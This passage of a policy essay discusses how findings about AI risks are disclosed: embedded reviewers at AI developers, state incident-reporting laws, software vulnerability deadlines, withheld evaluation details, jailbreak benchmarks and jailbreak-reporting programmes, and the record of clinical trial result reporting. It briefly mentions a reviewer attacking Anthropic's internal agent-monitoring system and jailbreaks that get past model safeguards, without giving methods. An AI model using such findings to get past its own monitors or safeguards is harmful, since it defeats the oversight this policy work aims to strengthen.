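Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside reviewers working in the developer's offices would also see findings early. Two trials suggest what such reviewers could find and what limits they could face. In March 2026, one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In METR and Redwood's later investigation at OpenAI, the reviewers could not query the model involved or directly read data from the relevant infrastructure. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

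The paper favours a detailed quarterly report covering the scope of the review, the findings and evidence, the uncertainties, and any recommendations that the developer has not yet acted on. The less detailed options are much weaker. A bare statement that a review took place may falsely reassure people, since it would be the same whether the result was good or bad. A summary gives the conclusion, but readers can't judge the evidence for it.

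The developer would see the report before publication and could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds. The reviewers would then tell readers whether a redaction affected the report's conclusions. This largely answers Hattingh's criticism, because somebody independent would have read the missing passage. Readers could ignore immaterial redactions and ask why the developer made the others.

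The paper also considers who should hear about a serious problem before the next report. Reviewers could have no formal way to raise it, or they could go to a senior employee responsible for safety, the board or another oversight body, or the government. The paper recommends that a named senior employee answer for the company's response and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. It also recommends that, as the system matures, the worst cases go to a government body if everything else has failed. The public would therefore normally read a detailed report every quarter, while officials would receive no special warning. The state laws give officials early warning and the public almost no detail, so the two systems could work well together.

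No law currently requires embedded assessments. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to them, but a company that invites reviewers can also negotiate what they see or stop inviting them. Reviewers who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes that both sides agree on access and editorial control beforehand and that developers be required to explain any refusal to provide information, though someone would still have to enforce these terms.

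### When only the regulator knows

Critics of this position fear that a regulator may do nothing with a finding that only it holds. The public can't tell whether officials have ignored a report it can't see.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve's on-site supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Fed's review a month later found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. US law keeps such warnings confidential, so depositors did not know about them. Banking has a special reason for this secrecy, because a published warning can start a run on a bank that might otherwise have survived. A published warning about an AI model carries no comparable danger unless it tells people how to misuse the model or attack the developer.

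Drug regulation provides evidence both for and against telling regulators before the public. The FDA regularly halts clinical trials after reading safety reports that the public never sees. But the larger Alzheimer's trial of rofecoxib continued after the FDA had asked Merck about the excess deaths. Outside scientists could have challenged Merck's answer if they had seen the figures.

The FDA could have stopped that trial, but California's Office of Emergency Services cannot make a developer change or withdraw a model under SB 53. It must review incident reports, and it may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Attorney General can seek penalties if a developer fails to report or breaks its own safety framework. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release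 of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. The objection is weaker in Europe, where the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Sending the same report to several offices makes inaction less likely. From 2027, a large American developer may have to report the same incident to one agency in California, one in New York and two in Illinois, and any of them could raise the alarm. Illinois's rule is probably the most useful because the report goes directly to the official who can sue, while New York's office only has to consider telling the Attorney General. But each office could assume that another is dealing with the problem, and none of them has to tell the public what it did.

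States could also fail to learn of some incidents. California may let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard, which need not require a report to the state. New York allows the same, but developers must send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. If a federal agency failed to act, New York officials would still know about the incident.

A fixed publication date would answer the critics more directly. If every incident report became public after a year, minus any details that were still dangerous or commercially valuable, officials would know that others would eventually judge their response, and they would have to decide within the year whether to warn people sooner. The existing yearly reports are a weak substitute because anonymised totals don't show whether the office handled a particular case well. A year would still be too long to wait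 for anyone harmed in the meantime, so the regulator would need a duty to release a warning early if the danger continued, as rule B requires after an injury.

New York may be able to add such a date without a new statute. The 2026 bill lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. But the office doesn't have to use this power, and a rule making incident reports public would expose the office's own decisions to criticism.

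## Withhold dangerous detail until defences exist

SB 53 allows redaction to protect commercial value as well as to prevent danger, but some people think only danger justifies delaying publication. They would let the battery company withhold the charger command until it had repaired the chargers, but would not allow further delay to protect its business.

Judging when the danger has passed is difficult. Software security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and some proposals for AI borrow their methods.

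### Deadlines for software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds one tells the program's maker privately and publishes the details later. In the meantime, the maker writes a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. Users usually can't repair the program themselves, so immediate publication would help attackers more than users.

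A software maker that controls the timetable has little reason to hurry. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many patches took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline and published when it expired, even if no patch existed. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* credits Project Zero with popularising the 90-day limit.

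By July 2025, the team had counted 1,927 flaws under this deadline since February 2015. Makers patched 1,629 of them (85 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. It allowed more time in only 10 of 2,103 cases, the longest being 216 days for two related processor flaws. The figures can't show how many flaws makers would have patched in time without a deadline, but the team reports that one maker's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years.

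### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it tells the public about each report within about a week of making it. The team names the maker and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details until later (Willis, 2025). The aim is to alert companies that build other firms' components into their own products, because a chip maker may finish a patch long before a phone company passes it on to phone owners.

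Willis argues that the announcements don't help attackers, because everyone already knows that complex software has flaws. He accepts that they may bring unwelcome attention to makers that supply their users directly.

The announcements let outsiders see who has missed a deadline. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 44 reports still within their deadlines and six whose deadlines had passed without a patch. Five of those six concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the two oldest had been open for 231 days. The list is less useful for judging whether users are safe, because for most patched flaws it gives the date the first known user's device received protection as "Unknown".

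This approach suits software because flaws are common, so news of another one reveals little. But if a developer announced that its model could help design a new kind of weapon, the announcement alone might give someone the idea.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would now publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker had patched it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Until November 2026, the team waited 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it. Silvanovich argues that attackers using language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. Attackers are also more likely to find the same flaw independently before the maker patches it.

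Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. Over three months of secrecy, the chance is about 14 per cent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30 per cent, the three-month chance rises to about 66 per cent, and an attacker will probably know about the flaw before users do. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no rate.

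Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, gives the risk that others will find the same flaws as a reason for shortening its own deadline. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, makers will get 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90. The table shows when the public would get details of a serious flaw reported on 1 March 2027.

| Rule | If the maker releases a patch on 20 March | If the maker never releases a patch |
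|---|---|---|
| Project Zero until November 2026 | 19 April | 30 May |
| Project Zero from February 2027 | 30 April | 30 April |
| Anthropic from January 2027 | 19 April for full details | 31 March |

Under Project Zero's new rule, a patch doesn't change the publication date unless the maker asks for an earlier one. The team dropped the repair condition partly because it was hard to apply. Makers and researchers often exchanged several messages before they agreed that a flaw was fixed, and makers now sometimes switch off part of a program instead of patching it. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. This is a problem for proposals to publish only once the danger has ended, because an experienced team found it too laborious to judge this for every flaw.

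Fixed deadlines also have drawbacks. Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline would expose users to unpatched flaws. They also warned that companies might fix the flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, or stop trying to meet the deadlines. For these reasons, the team is shortening the limit gradually. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

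Project Zero's older defence of publishing unpatched flaws also looks weaker now. The team argued that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone who could do it could find other flaws anyway. If AI makes that work easier, unpatched flaws become both more dangerous to publish and harder to keep secret.

Anthropic leaves more room for judgment. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maker that is making progress can get 14 more days, and the company generally accepts the maker's rating of a flaw's severity. A maker could therefore gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. Silvanovich refuses to consider severity because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic has also gone past its own deadline. In November 2026, it still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported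 more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

### Withholding parts of an AI evaluation

AI developers have to decide what to publish about tests that show how someone might misuse a model. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed dividing information about tests of biological risk into three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

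| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations of the study |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full description of the threat, detailed methods and analysis |
| 3 | Those who have to deal with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes the government | Specific ways round a model's safeguards, training data, private datasets |

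If a test shows that a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than its overall risk level. Some experts told the Forum that researchers need to disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. This approach is sensible, but it gives readers the least detail about the most dangerous models, and readers may take a thin report as a sign that something is wrong.

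The Forum gives a possible end to secrecy for only one kind of restricted information, specific weaknesses in a model. Researchers may share a weakness more widely after the developer has fixed it or after a preset time. The Forum suggests 12 months, about four times Project Zero's present limit.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure:

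- public release of the code, the results and, where the law allows, the data;
- public release with dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details redacted, and the reason on record;
- controlled access, in which vetted outsiders see the sensitive material under agreed terms;
- delayed release, in which researchers immediately publish the fact that they are withholding something and why, and publish the material once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

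The last level resembles Project Zero's early announcements. It gives the public no date for the material itself, but Navaie adds a procedure to stop the delay from continuing unnoticed. For each restriction, a committee of at least three people, including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, would have to state who could misuse the material and how, how much harm this might cause, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk enough. The committee would also choose a disclosure level and a date or condition for reconsidering it. A public log would list the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the members who approved the restriction.

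Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then examine it. The committee could still renew the restriction repeatedly, as EPA can for a chemical secret, but named people would be responsible for each renewal.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops tests for AI, uses a similar division. In October 2026 it published a test of how well eight AI models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the public can see each model's overall grade and how much less safe it became under attack. Results for each type of harm, such as violent crime, appear only as totals for all eight models together. MLCommons withholds the attack prompts and the code, but keeps the full evidence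 for authorised auditors and researchers. One member organisation has so far reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

MLCommons hides the prompts because attackers could use them and because developers could train their models to pass that particular test without making the models safer in general. The second reason would apply even to harmless prompts, for as long as MLCommons used the test.

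It also withheld separate figures for each model and type of harm until it could publish them with margins of error, because its automated evaluator made too many errors to support them. A delay for checking results should end when the measurement improves, whether or not the danger has passed.

### Researchers who report jailbreaks

Outside researchers complain that AI developers don't give them the terms that software researchers expect. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to xAI's safety address and received only an automated reply.

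OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and require them to sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent, so the secrecy can outlast the danger that justified it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

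Anthropic's 30-day deadline is for flaws it finds in other people's software, and that policy generally doesn't cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. The company has a more open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks on its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also warn other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

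Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the matter, since both have reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for them. But the terms they quote support their main complaint. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let a confidentiality agreement cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and to warn governments and other developers at any time.

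In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant officials at once. It would keep the details secret for a limited time while the developers made repairs, and then help the researcher publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI to the same centre, though developers don't have to respond. A clearinghouse would have to decide what to do if one developer repaired its model quickly and another did nothing, because publication would put the second developer's users at risk.

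### Can a company call a commercial secret dangerous?

If danger is the only accepted reason for delay, a company with a valuable secret has a strong incentive to call it dangerous. Outsiders struggle to check the claim because they can't read the withheld passage. Navaie warns that without a proper procedure, an exception for dangerous information could become "a cover for selective opacity".

The Forum's tiers already mix danger and commercial interest as reasons for secrecy. They keep training data private because of both possible misuse and "proprietary concerns", and they restrict detailed test methods that are either hazardous or commercially sensitive. Someone who accepts only danger as a reason would allow the hazardous methods to stay secret, but not those that are only commercially sensitive.

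A regulator can test a company's claim that information is too dangerous to publish by asking what event would end the danger. The battery company can answer that the charger command will stop being dangerous when the chargers reject it, but it has no such answer for the electrolyte recipe. The regulator can also ask to read the withheld passage in confidence. Information that is dangerous in a criminal's hands is usually safe with an official who can protect it, so a company that refuses may have another motive.

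The company's own severity ratings offer another check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers want to rate jailbreaks as minor because they advertise their models' resistance to attack. A developer that has called a jailbreak minor can't convincingly claim later that even a general description is too dangerous to publish. This check would work only if developers published their ratings of individual jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish only their grading criteria, and ask the clearinghouse to publish aggregate severity figures.

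The techniques that testers use to get the strongest performance from a model could help a rival improve its product and help an attacker misuse the model. Experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish these techniques, and the Forum suggested that a developer might instead publish the hours spent or the general approach. If danger were the only accepted reason for withholding them, the developer would have to publish the rest once the danger ended.

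Navaie's committee would make false claims harder, but a company's own safety team may replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. Important safety claims still need a named external reviewer, but the substitution reduces outside scrutiny where commercial motives are most likely. The committee would have a stronger reason to be honest if a regulator examined a random sample of restrictions and fined companies for false claims.

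### Dangers that never pass

Nobody can update a pathogen the way a company can update a charger, and developers can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. For such dangers, a promise to publish once defences exist may mean never publishing. MLCommons treats every publication as irreversible, and it expects totals across all the models to remain the most detailed results it ever publishes on indiscriminate weapons.

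Software flaws can be published at a deadline whether or not a fix exists, but this would be a bad policy for methods of making biological weapons. It works for software because the threat of publication pushes makers to write patches, and they usually do. Publishing a weapon method would put no comparable pressure on anyone, since no company could patch the problem. Others might discover the method independently, which would reduce the value of secrecy, but publication would still give it to people who could never have found it themselves.

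It can therefore be right to withhold the method permanently. The case for hiding the finding that a model can supply the method is much weaker. The public could usually learn the model's overall risk level and the developer's precautions, while officials and the scientists working on defences read the details. The Forum recognises an exception when even a general finding would confirm a specific new threat, but a developer should have to persuade someone outside the company that the exception applies.

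A restriction that seems permanent still needs a review date, because no patch will prompt anyone to look at it again. A vaccine may appear, the material may become public elsewhere, or experts may change their minds about whether publication would do more harm than good. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons now expects to include those figures in future releases, once it can give their margins of error.

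## Whether promised publication happens: the record of clinical trials

Anyone who accepts a delay, whether to protect a recipe or to give engineers time for a repair, expects the information to come out when the delay ends. It is too early to tell from chemical law how often that happens, because the first ten-year claims expired only in June 2026. Clinical trials have a longer record. Since 2007, American law has set a deadline for posting trial results in a public registry. The deadline applies to the trial's sponsor (the company, university or agency that starts and controls the trial), and outsiders can look up most of the sponsors that have missed it.

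### The American deadline

King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a law firm's note, traces the duty to disclose results to section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 and the regulations that carry it out, 42 CFR Part 11. These rules cover trials with some connection to the United States that test FDA-regulated drugs, vaccines or medical devices. They exclude phase 1 trials, the small early tests that mainly check whether a drug is safe, so the first signs of harm in people may fall outside the rules. The law covers a little under a quarter of all clinical trials, according to a 2021 estimate in The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, reprinted from the science magazine Undark.

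The sponsor has one year from the "primary completion date" to send its results to ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry run by the National Library of Medicine. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), define that date as the date of the last participant's final visit for measuring the trial's main outcome. A sponsor therefore can't delay the deadline by taking longer to analyze the data. The sponsor submits tables showing who took part, what happened to them and what side effects they had.

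A sponsor can get more time by certifying, before the one-year deadline, that it is still developing a product the FDA hasn't approved for any use. If the product is already on sale, the sponsor can certify that it has applied for approval of a new use or will do so within a year. The results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the product or turns it down, or 30 days after the sponsor has withdrawn its application and gone 210 days without resubmitting it. The delay ends two years after the sponsor certified, even if the FDA hasn't made a decision. A sponsor can also ask for an extension in exceptional circumstances.

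Suppose a trial of a new drug reaches its primary completion date on 1 March 2024, and its results are due on 1 March 2025. If the sponsor files a certificate on 15 February 2025, it can delay submitting the results until 15 February 2027 at the latest. If the FDA approves the drug on 1 June 2026, the sponsor must submit them by 1 July 2026. The longest ordinary wait is about three years from completion, because the sponsor can't renew the certificate the way a chemical company can renew a confidentiality claim.

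Missing the deadline brings no automatic fine. The FDA first sends the sponsor a Pre-Notice letter asking it to correct the violation. If that fails, the agency may issue a Notice of Noncompliance, which it lists on its website. A daily fine can begin only if the sponsor hasn't corrected the violation within 30 days of receiving the notice. The 2007 act set the fine at up to $10,000 a day, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) gives the current maximum as $15,107. At that rate, a sponsor that remained in violation for 100 days after the 30-day period could owe about $1.5 million. FDA slides on enforcement also list injunctions, criminal prosecution and the loss of grants as possible consequences.

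### Two in five on time

The rules were vague until the regulations took effect in January 2017, and the first deadlines under them came a year later. DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford downloaded the whole registry on 16 September 2019 and identified every trial whose results were due. DeVito and Goldacre repeated this analysis with data from 18 January 2021 in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*.

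| | September 2019 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials due to report | 4,209 | 8,863 |
| Submitted results on time | 1,722 (40.9%) | 3,499 (39.5%) |
| Submitted results late | 964 (22.9%) | 2,600 (29.3%) |
| Submitted nothing | 1,523 (36.2%) | 2,764 (31.2%) |

The share of sponsors meeting the deadline did not improve, but more of the late ones eventually reported. In the first study, sponsors had submitted results for half of the trials within 424 days of completion, 59 days after the deadline. Many late sponsors therefore missed the deadline by weeks or months, while about a third had submitted nothing.

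Registry staff check submitted results before making them public. By January 2021, sponsors had submitted results for 6,099 trials, but only 5,449 of these had passed the checks and appeared in full. That was about 61 per cent of the trials whose results were due.

Goldacre co-founded the AllTrials campaign for publishing trial results, so he has a stake in the subject. But the team released its data and code, and it resolved most doubtful cases in the sponsors' favour. It had to drop some trials because the registry doesn't disclose whether a trial is part of an application to the FDA. That information is commercially confidential, but it sometimes determines whether the law applies. Confidentiality therefore makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a sponsor has kept its promise to publish.

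The studies provide less evidence about sponsors that had permission to wait. In September 2019, a further 666 trials would have been due but held certificates of delay. DeVito and colleagues left them out of the compliance figures, and neither study checked whether certified trials reported results after the delay ended. The later study found that sponsors had requested delays for 1,354 trials, nearly nine in ten of them run by industry. Only 893 of those requests came before the one-year deadline. The other 461 came when the results were already overdue, typically by 72 days.

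### The FDA's figures for 2026

In April 2026, the FDA estimated that 29.6 per cent of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law and past their deadline had no results in the registry (FDA, 2026). It did not say how many trials the percentage was based on. The FDA measured only whether results had arrived, so its figure is best compared with the 36.2 per cent and 31.2 per cent in the last row of the table. On that comparison, the share of trials without results has fallen slowly, though the agency and the Oxford team may have chosen their trials differently.

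TranspariMED, which campaigns for publication of trial results, cites a lower figure. Its *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) reports that a widely used independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5 per cent. The group blames the drafting of the law, which makes officials search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) notes that in February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, which the Oxford team's tracker did not yet count. Depending on the source, between a fifth and a third of the results that American law requires are missing.

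On 30 March 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or hadn't passed the registry's checks. That is fewer than one and a half trials per recipient, so many recipients probably had only one trial outstanding. The agency told Undark that it had never contacted sponsors directly on this scale. It chose automated email because formal action requires staff to review each case.

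### Ten notices and no fines

The FDA had rarely gone further. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed eight Notices of Noncompliance, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. In November, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, had received letters in October. If both letters were formal notices, the total is at least ten, compared with more than 3,000 trials in the March emails.

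In May 2018, an FDA analyst told the Oxford team that the agency preferred voluntary compliance to legal action and would concentrate on riskier trials and repeat offenders. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. By 2026, the tracker that DeVito helps run put the sum at more than $120 billion, according to Undark. Sponsors would not have paid such sums, because most would have posted their results once the fines began.

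The few notices seem to have worked. UAEM, a campaign group that has petitioned the FDA to impose fines, called them "highly successful in yielding compliance" when there had been only five. The FDA's page lists a response letter for six of the eight sponsors, between 108 and 304 days after the notice. The law allows 30 days before fines can start, so the FDA may have been patient, although its letters may also come well after sponsors have fixed the problem. Eight cases are too few to show how sponsors in general would react, especially as the FDA chose them.

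Campaigners disagree about whether reminders are enough. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expects the March emails to prompt sponsors to report hundreds of missing results, since similar reminders from regulators have worked in Europe. DeVito told Undark that notification alone might scare enough sponsors into reporting. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to impose fines immediately. Christopher Morten, the law professor behind UAEM's petition, worried that the emails might be "more symbolic than substantive".

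TranspariMED plans to test Bruckner's prediction by obtaining the list of recipients under the Freedom of Information Act and naming the sponsors that still haven't reported. But a single round of emails may not change much. DeVito fears that the FDA won't send another, and the agency hasn't said whether it will. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the emails, had left the post by June (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026).

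Private lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than the FDA has. Greenberg Traurig warns its clients that injured patients could demand to see the FDA's messages and use a missing result as evidence that a company hid a danger. A gap in the registry could also complicate the sale of a company. The threat of lawsuits matters mainly to sponsors with a product on the market, and hardly at all to a university whose trial failed.

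### Europe's deferral of up to seven years

The European Union gave sponsors more freedom to delay publication. Its Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), opened in January 2022 and was supposed to make almost the whole file on each trial public. To protect commercial secrets, sponsors could redact documents or ask to defer their publication. According to EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023), the longest deferral depended on the type of trial. For early trials, the protocol (the trial's detailed plan) could stay secret for up to seven years after the trial ended.

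EMA's board voted in October 2023 to abolish deferral for every type of trial, and the new rules have applied since 18 June 2024. The board's reasons were mostly practical: the deferral function had proved complex to manage and keep secure, sponsors were unsure how to use it, and the public database was full of papers that few patients or researchers wanted. In its announcement, *Revised transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)*, the agency promised patients earlier access to the information they had called most relevant.

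The decision therefore provides no evidence about whether sponsors would have honoured their deferrals, and nobody will now find out. CTIS was less than two and a half years old, and the first seven-year deferral could not have run out before 2029. When the change was announced, it was unclear what would happen even to deferrals that sponsors had already obtained, according to A&O Shearman's *Updated transparency rules for EU clinical trials* (2023), a law firm's analysis.

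That analysis also compares the old and new dates for particular documents, and the change did not bring all of them forward.

| Document | Before 18 June 2024 | Since 18 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol of a phase 1 trial in adults | When officials decide on the trial, or up to 7 years after it ends | 30 months after the trial ends |
| Protocol of a phase 2 or 3 trial | When officials decide on the trial, or up to 5 years after it ends | When officials decide on the trial |
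| Protocol of a phase 4 trial, which tests a drug already on sale | When officials decide on the trial, or when the summary of results appears | When officials decide on the trial |
| Consent form and information sheet for a phase 1 trial | When officials decide on the trial, or up to 7 years after it ends | Never |

Publication has sped up most for phase 2 and 3 trials, which test whether a drug works. Patients considering one can now read its protocol as soon as officials have approved it, whereas the old rules let the sponsor withhold it for years after the trial ended. Some phase 1 documents now appear later. Sponsors that never asked for a deferral used to publish the protocol at the start of the trial, but it now stays hidden until 30 months after the trial ends. Children's phase 1 trials are an exception, as their protocols appear with the results.

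For adult phase 1 trials, the new system has in effect replaced an optional delay with an automatic one, which also covers the results. If such a trial is approved on 1 February 2027 and ends on 1 August 2027, the sponsor should give officials a summary of the results by 1 August 2028, but the public can't read it until 1 February 2030. The same wait applies to notices of serious breaches, urgent safety measures and unexpected events. For other trials, these notices become public once national authorities have assessed them, which is a much better rule for safety findings.

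One reason to treat early trials differently is that a published warning would help fewer people. Healthy volunteers get no treatment from a phase 1 trial, and few patients will be taking a drug still in development. A warning could still matter to volunteers in another company's trial of a similar drug. EMA can still publish confidential information when there is an overriding public interest, but expects to do so only in exceptional cases.

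Some documents are now never published for any type of trial, including the authorities' assessment reports and decision letters, their questions to the sponsor and its answers, and inspection reports. If officials suspend a trial, the public learns of the suspension immediately, but the accompanying documents stay secret, including what inspectors found.

Sponsors can no longer delay publication, so they now rely on redaction to protect commercial secrets in published documents, and A&O Shearman expects them to redact more. This may leave the public worse off in one respect. A deferred protocol eventually became public, though perhaps with some passages missing, but a redaction has no end date, and CTIS does not require a sponsor to restore the text after the drug is on sale and the secret has lost its value. EMA observed that heavily redacted documents are of little use to patients. Some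 of the 204 organisations and individuals that answered its consultation had asked to keep deferral for trials with many documents, because redacting them all would be too much work.

European sponsors have also missed their deadlines. An Oxford study in 2018, which DeVito and colleagues summarise, found that only 49.5 per cent of trials complied with the EU's earlier rule on reporting within 12 months. Bruckner has since found that about half of European trials do not report to the new system in time, according to Undark, though that study has not yet been peer reviewed. The two figures come from different registers, but they are no evidence that a newer database alone makes sponsors report on time.

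### Britain's new duty

The United Kingdom left the EU before CTIS opened and has kept a form of deferral. Under amended regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026, the sponsor of a medicine trial must register it publicly and publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's end, unless the sponsor has obtained a deferral. A trial that ended on the first day of the new rules has until the end of April 2027 to report, so it is too early to say whether sponsors will publish on time or how freely officials will grant deferrals.

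The duty fills a gap in the law. The study of thirty UK universities found 1,468 trials that had finished more than 395 days earlier and had no summary of results on ClinicalTrials.gov in October 2020. American law required results for only four of them, and no British or European law required the universities to post results there for the rest. Some of the results may have appeared in journals. When universities did post results, they did so an average of 981 days after the trial's completion. The new regulations apply only to medicines, so a university can still leave a trial of surgery or physiotherapy unreported without breaking them.

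### Neglect and concealment

Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, and some have done so. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, hid trials showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts. Merck's unpublished rofecoxib trials are another case. But a missing result is not by itself evidence of concealment, and the compliance figures suggest that concealment explains only part of the problem.

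Sponsors with little reason to hide results often have worse reporting records than companies. In the 2019 data, trials sponsored by the US government, which has no share price to protect, had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4 per cent. In 2021, industry reported 45.2 per cent of its trials on time, compared with about 35 per cent for everyone else. The number of studies a sponsor had registered mattered more. Among the quarter of trials with the least experienced sponsors by this measure, 19.4 per cent were reported on time, compared with 66.5 per cent among the quarter with the most experienced. A large company or university can employ someone to track deadlines, while a doctor running a first trial may not know that the law applies.

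Bruckner gives other ordinary explanations. Companies drop a drug for commercial reasons and lose interest in the paperwork. Academics move to another laboratory before writing up their results, or recruit too few patients and assume nobody will want the data. TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less of a problem in universities, where a researcher gains little from publishing the results of a treatment that failed.

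DeVito and colleagues found that industry trials were more likely than others to report around the deadline, but that once overdue, they were more likely to stay unreported. This pattern fits a company deciding to hide a result, but it also fits a company abandoning the drug and dismissing the staff who knew about the trial, and the registry doesn't show which of these happened.

Much of the information missing from the registry is also eventually published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, including some that the law did not cover. Only 46 per cent had results in the registry. When the researchers also counted journal articles, abstracts and posters, they found results for 58 per cent of the trials within two years of completion and 81 per cent within five.

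Neglect can mislead doctors as badly as concealment. If academics don't write up disappointing trials because no journal wants them, the published record will make treatments look better than they are, even though nobody set out to deceive. The motive matters more when choosing a remedy. A reminder like the March emails suits a researcher who forgot, and may be enough. It will do little to move a company that stands to lose sales by publishing, because the company would compare that loss with the expected fine, which has been close to zero since the FDA has never imposed one.

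A publication deadline also has no effect if the trial never reaches the date from which the deadline is counted. When the FDA approves a drug on limited evidence, it may order the manufacturer to study the drug's safety afterwards. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) found hundreds of these studies listed as delayed, some by more than a decade. A government spokesperson replied that delays can have legitimate causes and are not evidence of an unresolved safety problem. RAPS's *Study*, a news report of July 2026, describes research showing that manufacturers completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. Both reports can be right, because a study can finish years late and still count as complete.

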